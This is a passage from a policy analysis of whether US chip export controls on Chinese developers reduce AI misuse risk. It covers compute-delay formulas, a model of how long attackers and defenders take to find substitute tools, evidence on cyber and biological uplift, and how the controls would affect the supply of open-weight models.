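O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. Much of dangerous biology fits this description. For example, a beginner cannot easily guess how a laboratory modified a certain virus, and few documents explain it. Filtering has done less well against general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere in the data.

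Restricting training data can only partly limit a model's cyber skills. The details of a particular software flaw are precise knowledge that could be withheld, but the ability to find new flaws comes largely from understanding how programs work, and a model learns that from the same code and manuals that make it a useful programmer. OpenAI's attempts to make gpt-oss dangerous support this, since extra training helped the model much more in biology than in hacking.

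A model can also learn hacking by practice. A computer can check within seconds whether an attack on a test system worked, so a developer can reward successful attempts without showing the model any hacking manuals. In biology, the equivalent feedback often takes weeks of laboratory work. Anthropic says Z.ai built its hacking exercises from public records of software flaws. Moving those records to a restricted tier would hurt companies that need them to repair their own systems, and attackers already have copies.

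## Does delaying capable open models reduce harm?

Filtering training data can keep some knowledge out of a model, but limits on chips and on model outputs mostly delay developers from reaching the same ability. How much these limits improve safety depends on how long the delay lasts and how people use that time.

A delay reduces risk even if nobody uses the time to prepare, because nobody can attack with a model that does not exist yet. Suppose a published model would create a 1% chance of disaster every year. Over the next ten years, the total risk is about 9.6%. If a restriction delays publication by two years, the risk over the same ten years falls to 7.7%. If governments also use those two years to halve the yearly chance, it falls to 3.9%. In this invented example, the preparation reduces the risk more than the delay alone does.

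### From a cut in compute to a delay

A developer's effective compute is the compute it has multiplied by how efficiently its methods use it. Suppose that effective compute starts at E₀ and grows g-fold every year, through more chips and better methods together. After t years it reaches E₀ × gᵗ, which we can take as the amount needed for some dangerous ability. Now suppose a rule divides the developer's compute by k once, without changing how fast it grows afterwards. The developer needs d more years to reach the same ability:

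(E₀ ÷ k) × gᵗ⁺ᵈ = E₀ × gᵗ

This simplifies to gᵈ = k, so the delay follows the same formula as the lag between two countries with unequal compute:

d = ln k ÷ ln g years.

| Cut in compute | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a third (k = 1.5) | 4 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| Tenfold (k = 10) | 25 months | 15 months | 10 months |
| Hundredfold (k = 100) | 50 months | 31 months | 20 months |

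A hundredfold cut delays a developer only twice as long as a tenfold cut, so a long delay requires a very large cut. A five-year delay would take a 243-fold cut if g is 3 and about a millionfold cut if g is 16.

If renting abroad supplies about a third of China's AI compute, the top row is probably closest to the November rule's effect on the country as a whole. Moonshot could face a much larger cut.

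### How fast does the requirement fall?

The lowest value of g in the table comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who found that the pretraining compute needed for a given ability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three other estimates of 3 or 4, including a guess of 4 from Amodei. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives 3.5, and Bengio and colleagues give a range of 2 to 6.

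Newer data suggest faster progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, uses models from 2023 to 2025 to track the least compute needed to reach each level of ability. That compute fell by a median of 16-fold a year, or about 60-fold in a weighted average. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar method and gets a median of about 10-fold a year, but individual results range from 2-fold to 400-fold and the paper calls the method quite unreliable.

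Researchers disagree this much because they have little data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so many of the trend lines rest on a handful of models. Anson Ho, whose 2024 study gave the figure of 3, assumed that every company's methods were equally good at any given time. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a critic has argued that correcting this assumption could make the rate up to nine times slower. The article's best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. That range implies a delay of 7 to 40 months for a tenfold cut in compute.

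A tenfold gain in training efficiency each year is also hard to reconcile with the fairly similar designs of OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its training would have been about a million times more efficient. Epoch AI suspects that much of the gain comes from better data, including distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute.

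If that is right, the higher estimates fit open-weight developers better than the lower ones. A developer trying to match last year's best model can copy published methods and train on other models' answers (distillation), neither of which was available to the company that built that model. Chip limits would then delay followers by less than the older estimates imply, unless companies also stopped distillation.

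All these estimates cover only efficiency, but g also includes growth in compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a restricted developer's compute grew at that rate after the cut and efficiency tripled each year, g would be 7.5, and a tenfold cut would last 14 months instead of 25.

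### If compute stops growing

A government could cut a developer's compute tenfold and then also keep that compute from growing, so that only better methods would help the developer advance. At the same rates as before, an ability within the developer's reach on the day of the cut would arrive 25 months late, one that had been a year away would be 35 months late, and one that had been two years away would be 45 months late. The delay keeps growing under a cap, whereas a single cut adds a fixed amount.

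Better methods might also arrive more slowly, or help less, without more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes account for most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was the Chinchilla method of dividing compute between parameters and data. Both help more in larger training runs. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the transformer was 6 times as efficient as the older network at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A developer limited to small runs would miss much of the benefit of such an improvement, even if the details were published. If a cap reduced efficiency gains from threefold to twofold a year, the 25-month delay would become 40 months.

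*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* reaches a related conclusion using a theoretical model of the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

The evidence for this link is suggestive at best. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data, and a developer with capped compute could improve its data too.

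Chip controls on China fall somewhere between a single cut to the chip supply and a cap on it. They take away some of the chips companies use now and slow the growth of the remaining supply, but Huawei's output is rising and the United States still licenses some H200 sales.

### Who reaches an ability first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why falling costs do not simply help small developers catch up. It describes two effects of cheaper chips and better methods. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given ability. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that anyone with a fixed budget can train a better model than before.

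Together, these effects mean that the richest developers gain each ability first and others gain it later. For example, as efficiency improves, a large AI company would be the first to build a model that finds serious software flaws, followed by a medium-sized business and finally a hobbyist. By the time the hobbyist succeeded, the large company would have a much better model.

Large developers will usually discover a dangerous ability before criminals can build it. The developers can then warn others, and use their better models to find and repair flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. Pilz and colleagues say that how well these defences work depends on how much time passes between the discovery of an ability and its spread. A developer that publishes its weights gives up this time, because people who can't afford to train such a model can then download it.

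A restriction on everyone's compute would help defenders less than the length of the delay suggests. If a rule delays both the leading companies and the open-weight developers behind them by a year, defenders still have the same number of months to use the better models before open-weight developers catch up. Restricting only the followers gives defenders more time. This is an argument for the American approach of limiting China but not the leading American companies, provided that those companies keep their weights private and actually help others prepare.

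Pilz and colleagues also describe two cases in which a lead is much less useful. Some tasks have a ceiling, beyond which a better model makes no practical difference, so followers eventually catch up. Other fields favour the attacker. For instance, a more capable model might fail to find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. They also note that some dangerous tools need little compute. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train.

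### A model of who is delayed

Withholding a model may not delay attackers and defenders equally. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a laboratory deciding whether to publish an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence. The laboratory can keep the model behind a controlled service, give chosen defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish with safeguards, or publish with few restrictions.

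If a laboratory withholds an AI model, sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies and organised criminals can find a substitute, perhaps by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model or using a foreign one. Defenders can look for substitutes too, but many have less money and are less able to use illegal methods. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get.

Commey assumes that each group's chance of finding a substitute stays constant over time, at a rate of λ per year, which makes the average wait 1/λ years. In the baseline case, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 13 and 17 months. Under these assumptions, withholding a model gives sophisticated adversaries more time with the ability than defenders get, because adversaries find substitutes faster.

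If a group finds a substitute for the model's ability at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Publishing the model at that point adds the same share of the ability's full benefit for that group. At the baseline rates, publication after one year adds about half of the full benefit for defenders and 39% for sophisticated adversaries. Opportunistic attackers gain nearly all of it, because almost none of them would have found a substitute by then. Publication can therefore increase total harm even though it helps defenders more than it helps the most capable attackers.

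With the baseline values, the best policy is to give defenders a head start of about 1.7 years and then publish with safeguards. Immediate publication with safeguards is a close second, controlled access is third, and publication with few restrictions is last. Commey warns against treating the 1.7 years as a recommendation, because the calculation allowed a head start of at most two years.

The ranking depends heavily on the assumed values. Commey tried 2,048 combinations, and immediate publication with safeguards was best in 44% of them and permanent control in 18%. Permanent control's share fell to 8% with a narrower range of values and rose to 32% with a wider one. Commey chose the values to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data, so these percentages are not probabilities. Nobody has measured how long sophisticated attackers take to find substitutes, how many people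 attack only because a model is free to download, or how quickly defenders turn access into working protection.

The model also assumes that a substitute is either good enough or useless, and that each group searches independently. One strong open release would violate the second assumption by helping attackers and defenders on the same day. The model's most useful part for judging chip limits is a formula that does not depend on the disputed estimates of harm and benefit.

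### How much time defenders need

Suppose chosen defenders get an AI model now and the public gets an equivalent after τ years. If defenders finish deploying protection at a rate μ per year, the chance that they finish before either publication or a sophisticated adversary's own success is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey uses this to study a planned release. A chip limit on open-weight developers would have a similar effect if it lengthened τ, the time until somebody publishes a model of equal ability. The next table keeps Commey's baseline λ of 0.95 and compares a quick defence with a slow one:

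| Average time to deploy the defence | 6 months' warning | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 months (Commey's baseline) | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| 5 years | 8% | 12% | 16% |

The quick defence benefits most from the first six months of delay. Further delay soon stops helping because a sophisticated adversary may find another route anyway. Even two years is rarely enough for the slow defence. The formula probably makes the slow defence look better than it is, since it allows a small chance that a five-year project finishes in a few weeks.

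Repairing software can resemble the first row, while developing protection against an engineered virus looks more like the second. A delay of a few months is therefore easier to justify as protection against hacking than against biological weapons, although biological weapons could do far more damage.

### Cyberattacks

In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, Critical for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework and one that no earlier OpenAI model had reached. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute had put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in its cyber tests. If that lag held, open-weight models as capable as Astra would appear between January and April 2027.

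This is only an extrapolation. The July figure is based on two open models, and the institute made no prediction about Astra. Its longer tests, which simulate attacks on whole networks, covered only a few networks, and the institute considers them weaker evidence than its 70 shorter tasks. Kimi K3 also did much worse than the best closed models at the hardest kind of software exploit, so open models may take longer to match the most dangerous abilities than the average lag suggests. China's proposed export bans on hacking tools might stop a developer from publishing a model with those abilities. But the institute's earlier tests in 2025 put the lag at six to ten months, so the lag had been shrinking.

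According to the delay formula, a company that lost a third of its compute would fall behind by a further two to four months. That delay could help if defenders were already fixing software flaws quickly. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that collects flaws found with the help of AI, checks them and sends the most urgent to the government and to operators of critical infrastructure. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone repaired the flaws, so no one can yet tell how much a few extra months would achieve.

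Zhang cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards thinking AI will favour attackers in cybersecurity, at least in the short term. An attacker needs to find only one flaw in any of the systems a defender has to guard, and the defender may not trust an unreliable AI tool to change important software. The cost of running an open model is unlikely to deter attackers. The British institute estimated that a long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at advertised prices. These estimates exclude staff and the work of getting into a real target.

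Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies' security analyses found criminals and government-linked groups using AI tools in real cyberattacks. People also use AI for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images. But little systematic data exists on how common or severe these harms are, and the reports do not show how much of the damage depended on open weights. Companies can observe misuse on their own services much more easily than misuse of a downloaded model, so their reports are a poor basis for comparing the two.

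Delaying the next generation of open models through chip limits can prevent only harms that require abilities open models do not yet have. It does not stop someone who makes fake images, because they can keep using models that are already public.

### Biological weapons

There is less evidence on biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Zhang notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's leading closed models on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models in that test scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

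An AI model that answers written questions well may still not help a beginner in a laboratory. Researchers measure this help, called uplift, by comparing what people achieve with and without a model. A randomised trial published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026 tested whether models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory work, and found no significant difference on its main measure.

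This result is good evidence that those models did not turn novices into competent virologists. It does not rule out a smaller benefit, and it does not cover trained biologists, who might use a model differently, or the much stronger models released in 2026. Open models trail closed ones by less than a year on general tests, so people can probably already download models as good as those in the trial. The trial therefore offers some reassurance about older open models, but almost none about those that chip limits might delay.

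Supporters of delay can reply that a government should not wait for proof of uplift, because nobody can withdraw a published model. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it also supports repeating the trial with each new generation of models while they are still closed. If the result changed, governments would have a few months to respond before an open-weight model caught up. They could stockpile protective equipment or tighten screening of synthetic DNA orders, but they probably could not develop a new vaccine.

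### Whose models the rules delay

Chip export rules depend on where a company has its headquarters, even though the danger of a published model depends on what it can do. For now, the rules still affect the developers of many of the strongest open-weight models, because those developers are Chinese. Chinese developers have also done less public safety testing than OpenAI did for gpt-oss, so limiting their chips affects some of the releases that most need attention.

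But the rules do nothing to delay an American company that has plenty of chips from publishing an equally dangerous model. Meta, for example, plans to release the weights of the next version of Muse Spark. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* makes a similar point about the attack on Hugging Face, where the danger did not depend on which of the two countries a model came from or on whether it was open or closed.

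Attackers need only one suitable model, so they can get it as soon as any developer publishes one. Suppose Chinese developers would publish models with some dangerous ability at a rate of 0.6 a year and everyone else at a rate of 0.3. Independent rates add, as in Commey's model, so the average wait for the first publication is 1 ÷ 0.9 years, or about 13 months. If chip controls halve the Chinese rate, the average wait rises to 20 months. If they stop Chinese publication, it rises to 40 months, and the remaining risk comes entirely from developers the controls do not cover.

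Export controls on open models do little about domestic misuse, according to Just Security. Chip controls do slightly better, because if they prevent a Chinese model from being released, American criminals can't use it either. But those criminals can still use any model that an American company publishes.

The difference between Amodei's two fears, a rival state's lead and misuse by anyone, affects how to judge a delay:

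| | Slowing a rival state | Preventing misuse by anyone |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | The gap between the two countries' best models | The date when someone first publishes a dangerous model |
| A model the rival trains in secret | Matters a great deal | Matters only if it leaks or the state uses it |
| A dangerous model published by an American company | Gives the rival a free copy | Gives everyone a free copy |
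| When a delay is useful | While the lead lasts | If defenders finish preparing in time |

Commey's model includes a state that already has an equivalent AI model. Withholding another one does not make that state less capable, but it takes a tool away from defenders, so it makes sense only if the misuse and lasting harm it prevents are worse than the loss to defenders. The same reasoning suggests that evidence about the Chinese army should count for little in deciding whether an American company may publish a model that the army can already match.

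Publishing a model that the Chinese army cannot match defeats the aims of keeping its abilities from the army and from criminals. Suppose chip controls kept Chinese developers from building a model as good as Astra until 2028, but an American company published one in January 2027. The Chinese army could download it that day, and so could any criminal with enough hardware to run it. The controls would have delayed Chinese companies by a year without keeping the ability from anyone who wanted to misuse it.

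## What happens to the supply of open models?

Chip controls that delay a Chinese open-weight model delay it for all its users, criminal or not. This affects many people, because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* (Transpacifica, July 2026), Graham Webster of Stanford University wrote that Chinese labs supplied practically all the world's up-to-date open language models.

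### Who makes open models and who builds on them

In early November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of K3 with the same 2.8 trillion parameters. It ranks first among open-weight models and 13th overall on Agent Arena, which scores models on long tasks from real users, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. In Moonshot's own tests, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a benchmark of command-line work, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. It scored 39.4% on a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 65.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The other open models in the comparison came from DeepSeek and Z.ai, which are also Chinese companies.

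People download Alibaba's Qwen models far more than any others. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts 153.6 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, more than twice the combined total of eight other leading developers. Download counts measure use only roughly, because an automated system may fetch the same file many times. They also vary by source. Jordamøn (2026) says in *The open-source runway* that Qwen passed a billion downloads by January, but *The ATOM Report* puts the total at 942 million in March.

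Derived models, which other people make by training a published model further, are better evidence that developers depend on Qwen. *The ATOM Report* finds that 69% of new derived models in February were based on Qwen and 11% on Meta's Llama. The National Law Review puts Qwen's share at roughly 40%. The two sources probably count different sets of models, but Qwen leads in both.

Several national AI projects also start from Chinese weights. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with some funding from the government's AI programme. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. The Japanese lab Abeja used public money to build a model on Qwen. The teams behind Sea-Lion, Singapore's flagship model, and K2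 Think, in the United Arab Emirates, have also moved to Qwen.

The National Law Review reports that American models underlie more than a third of the national projects that start from an open model. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma notes that developers in Southeast Asia have deliberately mixed American and Chinese models to avoid relying on either country. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) argues that countries depend more on the next release than on the weights they have already downloaded. Chip controls cannot take DeepSeek V3 away from Rakuten, but they could make Rakuten wait longer for a better model to build on.

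### What developers outside China offer

OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use. By the spring of 2026, more people had adopted it than had adopted the models from Mistral, a French developer with a much longer record of open releases. But gpt-oss has roughly the general ability of o4-mini, a closed model from April 2025, so it is now well behind K3.1 Pro.

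Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma each still account for about a tenth of new derived models, although both companies have released few new versions. Llama's licence restricts some commercial use. Meta released a newer open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026. It also plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which could do more to reduce dependence on China. According to the National Law Review, Mistral is the only lab outside the United States and China that observers consistently describe as near the frontier, but its flagship is a strong open-weight model rather than a frontier one.

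Sharma writes that most American labs treat open models as a side project. The exception is Nvidia, which wants to sell chips. It has been making deals with governments that want national AI systems, and Shivam reports that it is working with other developers to widen access to open models.

Chinese models do not always come with looser licences. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which is as permissive as OpenAI's. Moonshot requires a separate agreement with any company that sells K3.1 Pro as a service and earns more than $20 million a year, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Alibaba published many earlier Qwen models under Apache 2.0 but wrote its own licence for the largest one, as the Qwen page on Hugging Face shows.

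### How a chip shortage can close models

A developer that is short of chips finishes fewer large models. Moonshot and Z.ai expect the November rule to delay their models. DeepSeek already postponed a model in August 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025).

The developer may also stop publishing its best models, so that customers have to pay for access and help fund the next one. Alibaba is the main example:

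| Alibaba's model | Date | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed, the first major Qwen model without open weights |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Spring 2026 | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Open, the first in the Max class |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Closed |

Jordamøn attributes Alibaba's closed releases to its financial targets, which include $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years. Alibaba still publishes smaller models because they bring in customers. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, argues that developers who run an open Qwen model on their own machines also rent cloud computing for their finished products.

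The evidence that a chip shortage caused these decisions is weak. Alibaba closed its first flagship more than a year before the US restricted renting chips overseas, and it opened Qwen3.8-Max while Chinese developers were complaining of a shortage. Competition is a better explanation for the August release. Moonshot had promised to publish K3's weights but was still selling access to the model, and The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* suggests that Alibaba wanted to disrupt Moonshot's momentum. Alibaba still kept extra features for commercial use in its hosted version, as 凤凰网's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026) notes.

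A chip shortage could still strengthen the financial motive not to train open models. Training a model to give away earns nothing directly, and it uses chips that could earn money immediately by serving paying customers.

### How a chip shortage can open them

A chip shortage can also encourage companies to release open models. Mint's 2025 article *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* argues that Chinese companies published weights partly because they lacked the chips to serve customers themselves. An American host could legally buy the Nvidia chips that DeepSeek could not, and run DeepSeek's model on them.

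Publishing a model's weights costs a company less when chips are scarce, provided that competition from other hosts does not force it to cut its price. Suppose 3 million people want to subscribe, but the company has enough chips to serve only 1 million. If it publishes the weights and half of the 3 million go to other hosts, 1.5 million still want its service, so it sells as much as before. With enough chips for all 3 million, it would lose half its sales. Moonshot's licence reduces the risk of a price cut, because large hosts have to negotiate with Moonshot.

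Moonshot's behaviour in July fits this account. The Indian Express' *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.8 Max days after Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Moonshot paused new subscriptions on 19 July because demand was straining its chips. Eight days later, Moonshot published K3's weights, along with some of the software that makes such a large model run efficiently. But it had promised the weights on 16 July, before it announced any strain, so the shortage could have prompted the decision only if Moonshot had foreseen it. Sharma cites reports that Moonshot's revenue from selling access to its models has tripled since K3 came out. Publishing the weights evidently did not ruin its business, although a popular new model would have raised revenue anyway.

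Comparing companies also gives the argument some support. Webster noted in July that the top products of Alibaba and ByteDance were closed. Both companies have large cloud businesses that can serve many customers. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai are much smaller and publish their best models. This pattern could arise because a lack of chips encourages openness or because small companies need the publicity more. Five companies are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

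Even if a shortage makes developers more willing to publish, it may reduce the total number of open models. For example, if Chinese developers finished ten flagship models a year and published six, a chip shortage that doubled the time each model took would cut their output to five. Even if they published all five, they would release fewer open flagships a year than before.

### Beijing's own limits

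The Chinese government sends mixed signals about open models. In July Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but in the same speech he warned about how fast AI was advancing, according to The Wire China (2026). That week 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a new Shanghai-based organisation meant to spread Chinese AI abroad. In October two ministries proposed requiring export licences for the largest and highest-ranked Chinese models, with automatic approval for open releases.

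ChinaTalk points out that companies have an incentive to publish large models before the rule becomes final, because the proposed controls would not cover technology that is already public. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, which exceeds the proposed limit of 2 trillion parameters, about a week after the draft came out and published the weights less than two weeks later. Moonshot might well have released the model without the draft, since it also published K2 and K3. K3.1 Pro is also a further-trained version of K3, whose weights were already public.

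Moonshot made K3.1 Pro somewhat worse at hacking by removing cybersecurity data from its training. The company says the published model solves 81% of the problems in one of its internal tests, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that data. K3.1 Pro still scored 74.7% on ExploitBench in Moonshot's own testing, well above the 54.4% the company reported for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In July, the British and American institutes had measured K3 at only 32% on ExploitBench, though they may have run the test differently.

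Alibaba released Qwen4-Max without the weights on 16 November, the day after public comments on the draft closed. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that the company also added security measures, after several incidents had raised concern about open-weight models and hacking. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) notes that Alibaba promised smaller open versions "soon" but gave no sizes, licence or date. Alibaba had kept most of its flagships closed for a year before the draft existed, so the draft isn't needed to explain why Qwen4-Max is closed, although the model's 2.4 trillion parameters make it a plausible reason. Qwen3.8-Max needs more explanation because it was an exception to Alibaba's usual practice.

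In July, Webster listed two signs that would suggest Beijing was restricting open releases: labs that used to publish their top models would start keeping them closed, and open models would come with government-required limits. The decisions about Qwen4-Max and K3.1 Pro somewhat resemble these signs, but nobody has shown that the government asked for either one.

The draft would matter more for future models. Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), and ChinaTalk expects the next releases from DeepSeek and Z.ai to pass 2 trillion. Most new Chinese flagships might then need a licence. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is not cutting off the supply now but is making clear that it could.

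Beijing also has a strong reason to keep supplying open models. Kendra Schaefer, who follows technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, told the Trivium China Podcast in July that companies everywhere want cheap AI they can control, and only Chinese developers really offer it. She thought a permanent ban on exporting open models would sacrifice the most international momentum Chinese technology had ever had.

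The American and Chinese limits would add to each other. Chip controls reduce the number of flagships that Chinese developers can finish, and Beijing's licences could reduce the number that foreigners can download. In the earlier example, a shortage cut the yearly total from ten flagships to five. If Beijing then held back two of those, foreigners would get at most three, down from six. Washington could reduce the supply further by punishing American companies that host Chinese models, as officials considered doing in July.

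### Who would lose

Start-ups would be among the first to notice. Jordamøn cites one investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz who estimated that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. That seems too high for start-ups as a whole. Still, a start-up that uses a Chinese model because it is cheap would have to keep using it as it ages or pay more for a closed one. Thorbecke expects a Chinese cut-off to hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions more than the Chinese AI industry.

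Few of these users have enough chips to run the flagships themselves, so most download small models or pay a hosting service. A delayed flagship affects them differently from one that is finished but kept closed. If Alibaba keeps Qwen4-Max closed, it can still use the model's answers to train small models and publish those. If it never has the chips to finish a flagship, it won't have those answers to train on, and its small models may improve more slowly too.

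Countries without large AI developers have the most to lose, because closed American models are a poor replacement for open ones if a government wants control. At the G7 summit in June, French President Macron warned about relying on a supplier that "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". The US government had just cut off Anthropic's foreign customers. Shivam reports that companies in India that use DeepSeek and Qwen now also face uncertainty about future releases from China.

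### What could replace the lost models

Switching to another open model is still fairly easy. Sharma describes dependence on Chinese models as shallow today, because a ministry could retrain its system on an American model within months. Switching will become harder as engineers build more tools and derived models around Qwen or DeepSeek. It also requires an American or European model worth switching to.

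Governments could pay for an open model. At $2 an hour per H100, a training run as large as China's biggest so far, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would cost about $28 million. The whole project would cost many times more, since the developer must also pay for data, staff and failed experiments. The European Union or Japan could still afford it. The EU already has a programme to build large AI computing centres, and India, Japan and South Korea fund national programmes.

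Money and chips do not guarantee an independent model. South Korea reportedly dropped the internet company Naver from its national programme because Naver had used components trained by other developers. Nearly all these programmes also rely on Nvidia's hardware, which leaves them exposed to American export rules. Singapore is especially vulnerable because its Sea-Lion model builds on China's Qwen models, which scarcer chips in China could delay. Since November, exporters have also needed an American licence to send Singapore the chips it would use to train a replacement.

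Sharma wants the United States to offer other countries good open models together with affordable computing power and financing. She says almost no one is doing this now, and that Washington's export programmes have mostly not been put into practice. A government could also pay a private lab to publish a model it would otherwise keep closed. That would be quicker than starting a national lab, but the payment would have to cover the sales the lab expected to lose.

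### The effect on safety research

Safety researchers also need open weights to examine what happens inside a model, to retrain it as an attacker would, or to test whether a protection survives that retraining. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) studied which models researchers use in papers about language models. Among 2026 papers that used only one family of models, 44% used an open-weight family, and 60.5% of those used a Chinese one. About 27% of these single-family papers therefore used Chinese open-weight models. The figure covers all kinds of language model research, so the share in safety research could be higher or lower.

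If open models fall another year behind closed ones, outside researchers will study systems that lack the newest abilities. A protection that works on an older model may fail on a stronger one, and nobody outside the companies could retrain the stronger one to check. The companies could run the tests, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but outsiders would have to trust results they could not repeat.

The damage would be smaller for research that does not need a flagship model. O'Brien and colleagues trained their own small models to test data filtering, and few university groups could afford to retrain a model the size of K3.1 Pro anyway. Many researchers could continue their work as long as developers keep publishing good small models. The damage would be greater for studies of whether a dangerous ability or a protection changes with model size, because they need large models as well as small ones.

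The policy is also partly intended to reduce the supply of strong open models. A shortage helps prevent misuse if it pushes developers towards closed releases, which they can monitor, but it makes misuse harder to prevent if it encourages them to publish weights for others to host. The evidence so far does not show which effect is larger.

The substitutes have the same problem. If a government pays for an open model as capable as the ones its chip controls have delayed, criminals will regain access to those capabilities along with start-ups and researchers. Worst-case testing and tiered release would let vetted researchers study a dangerous model without making it public, but start-ups and smaller countries could not use it.
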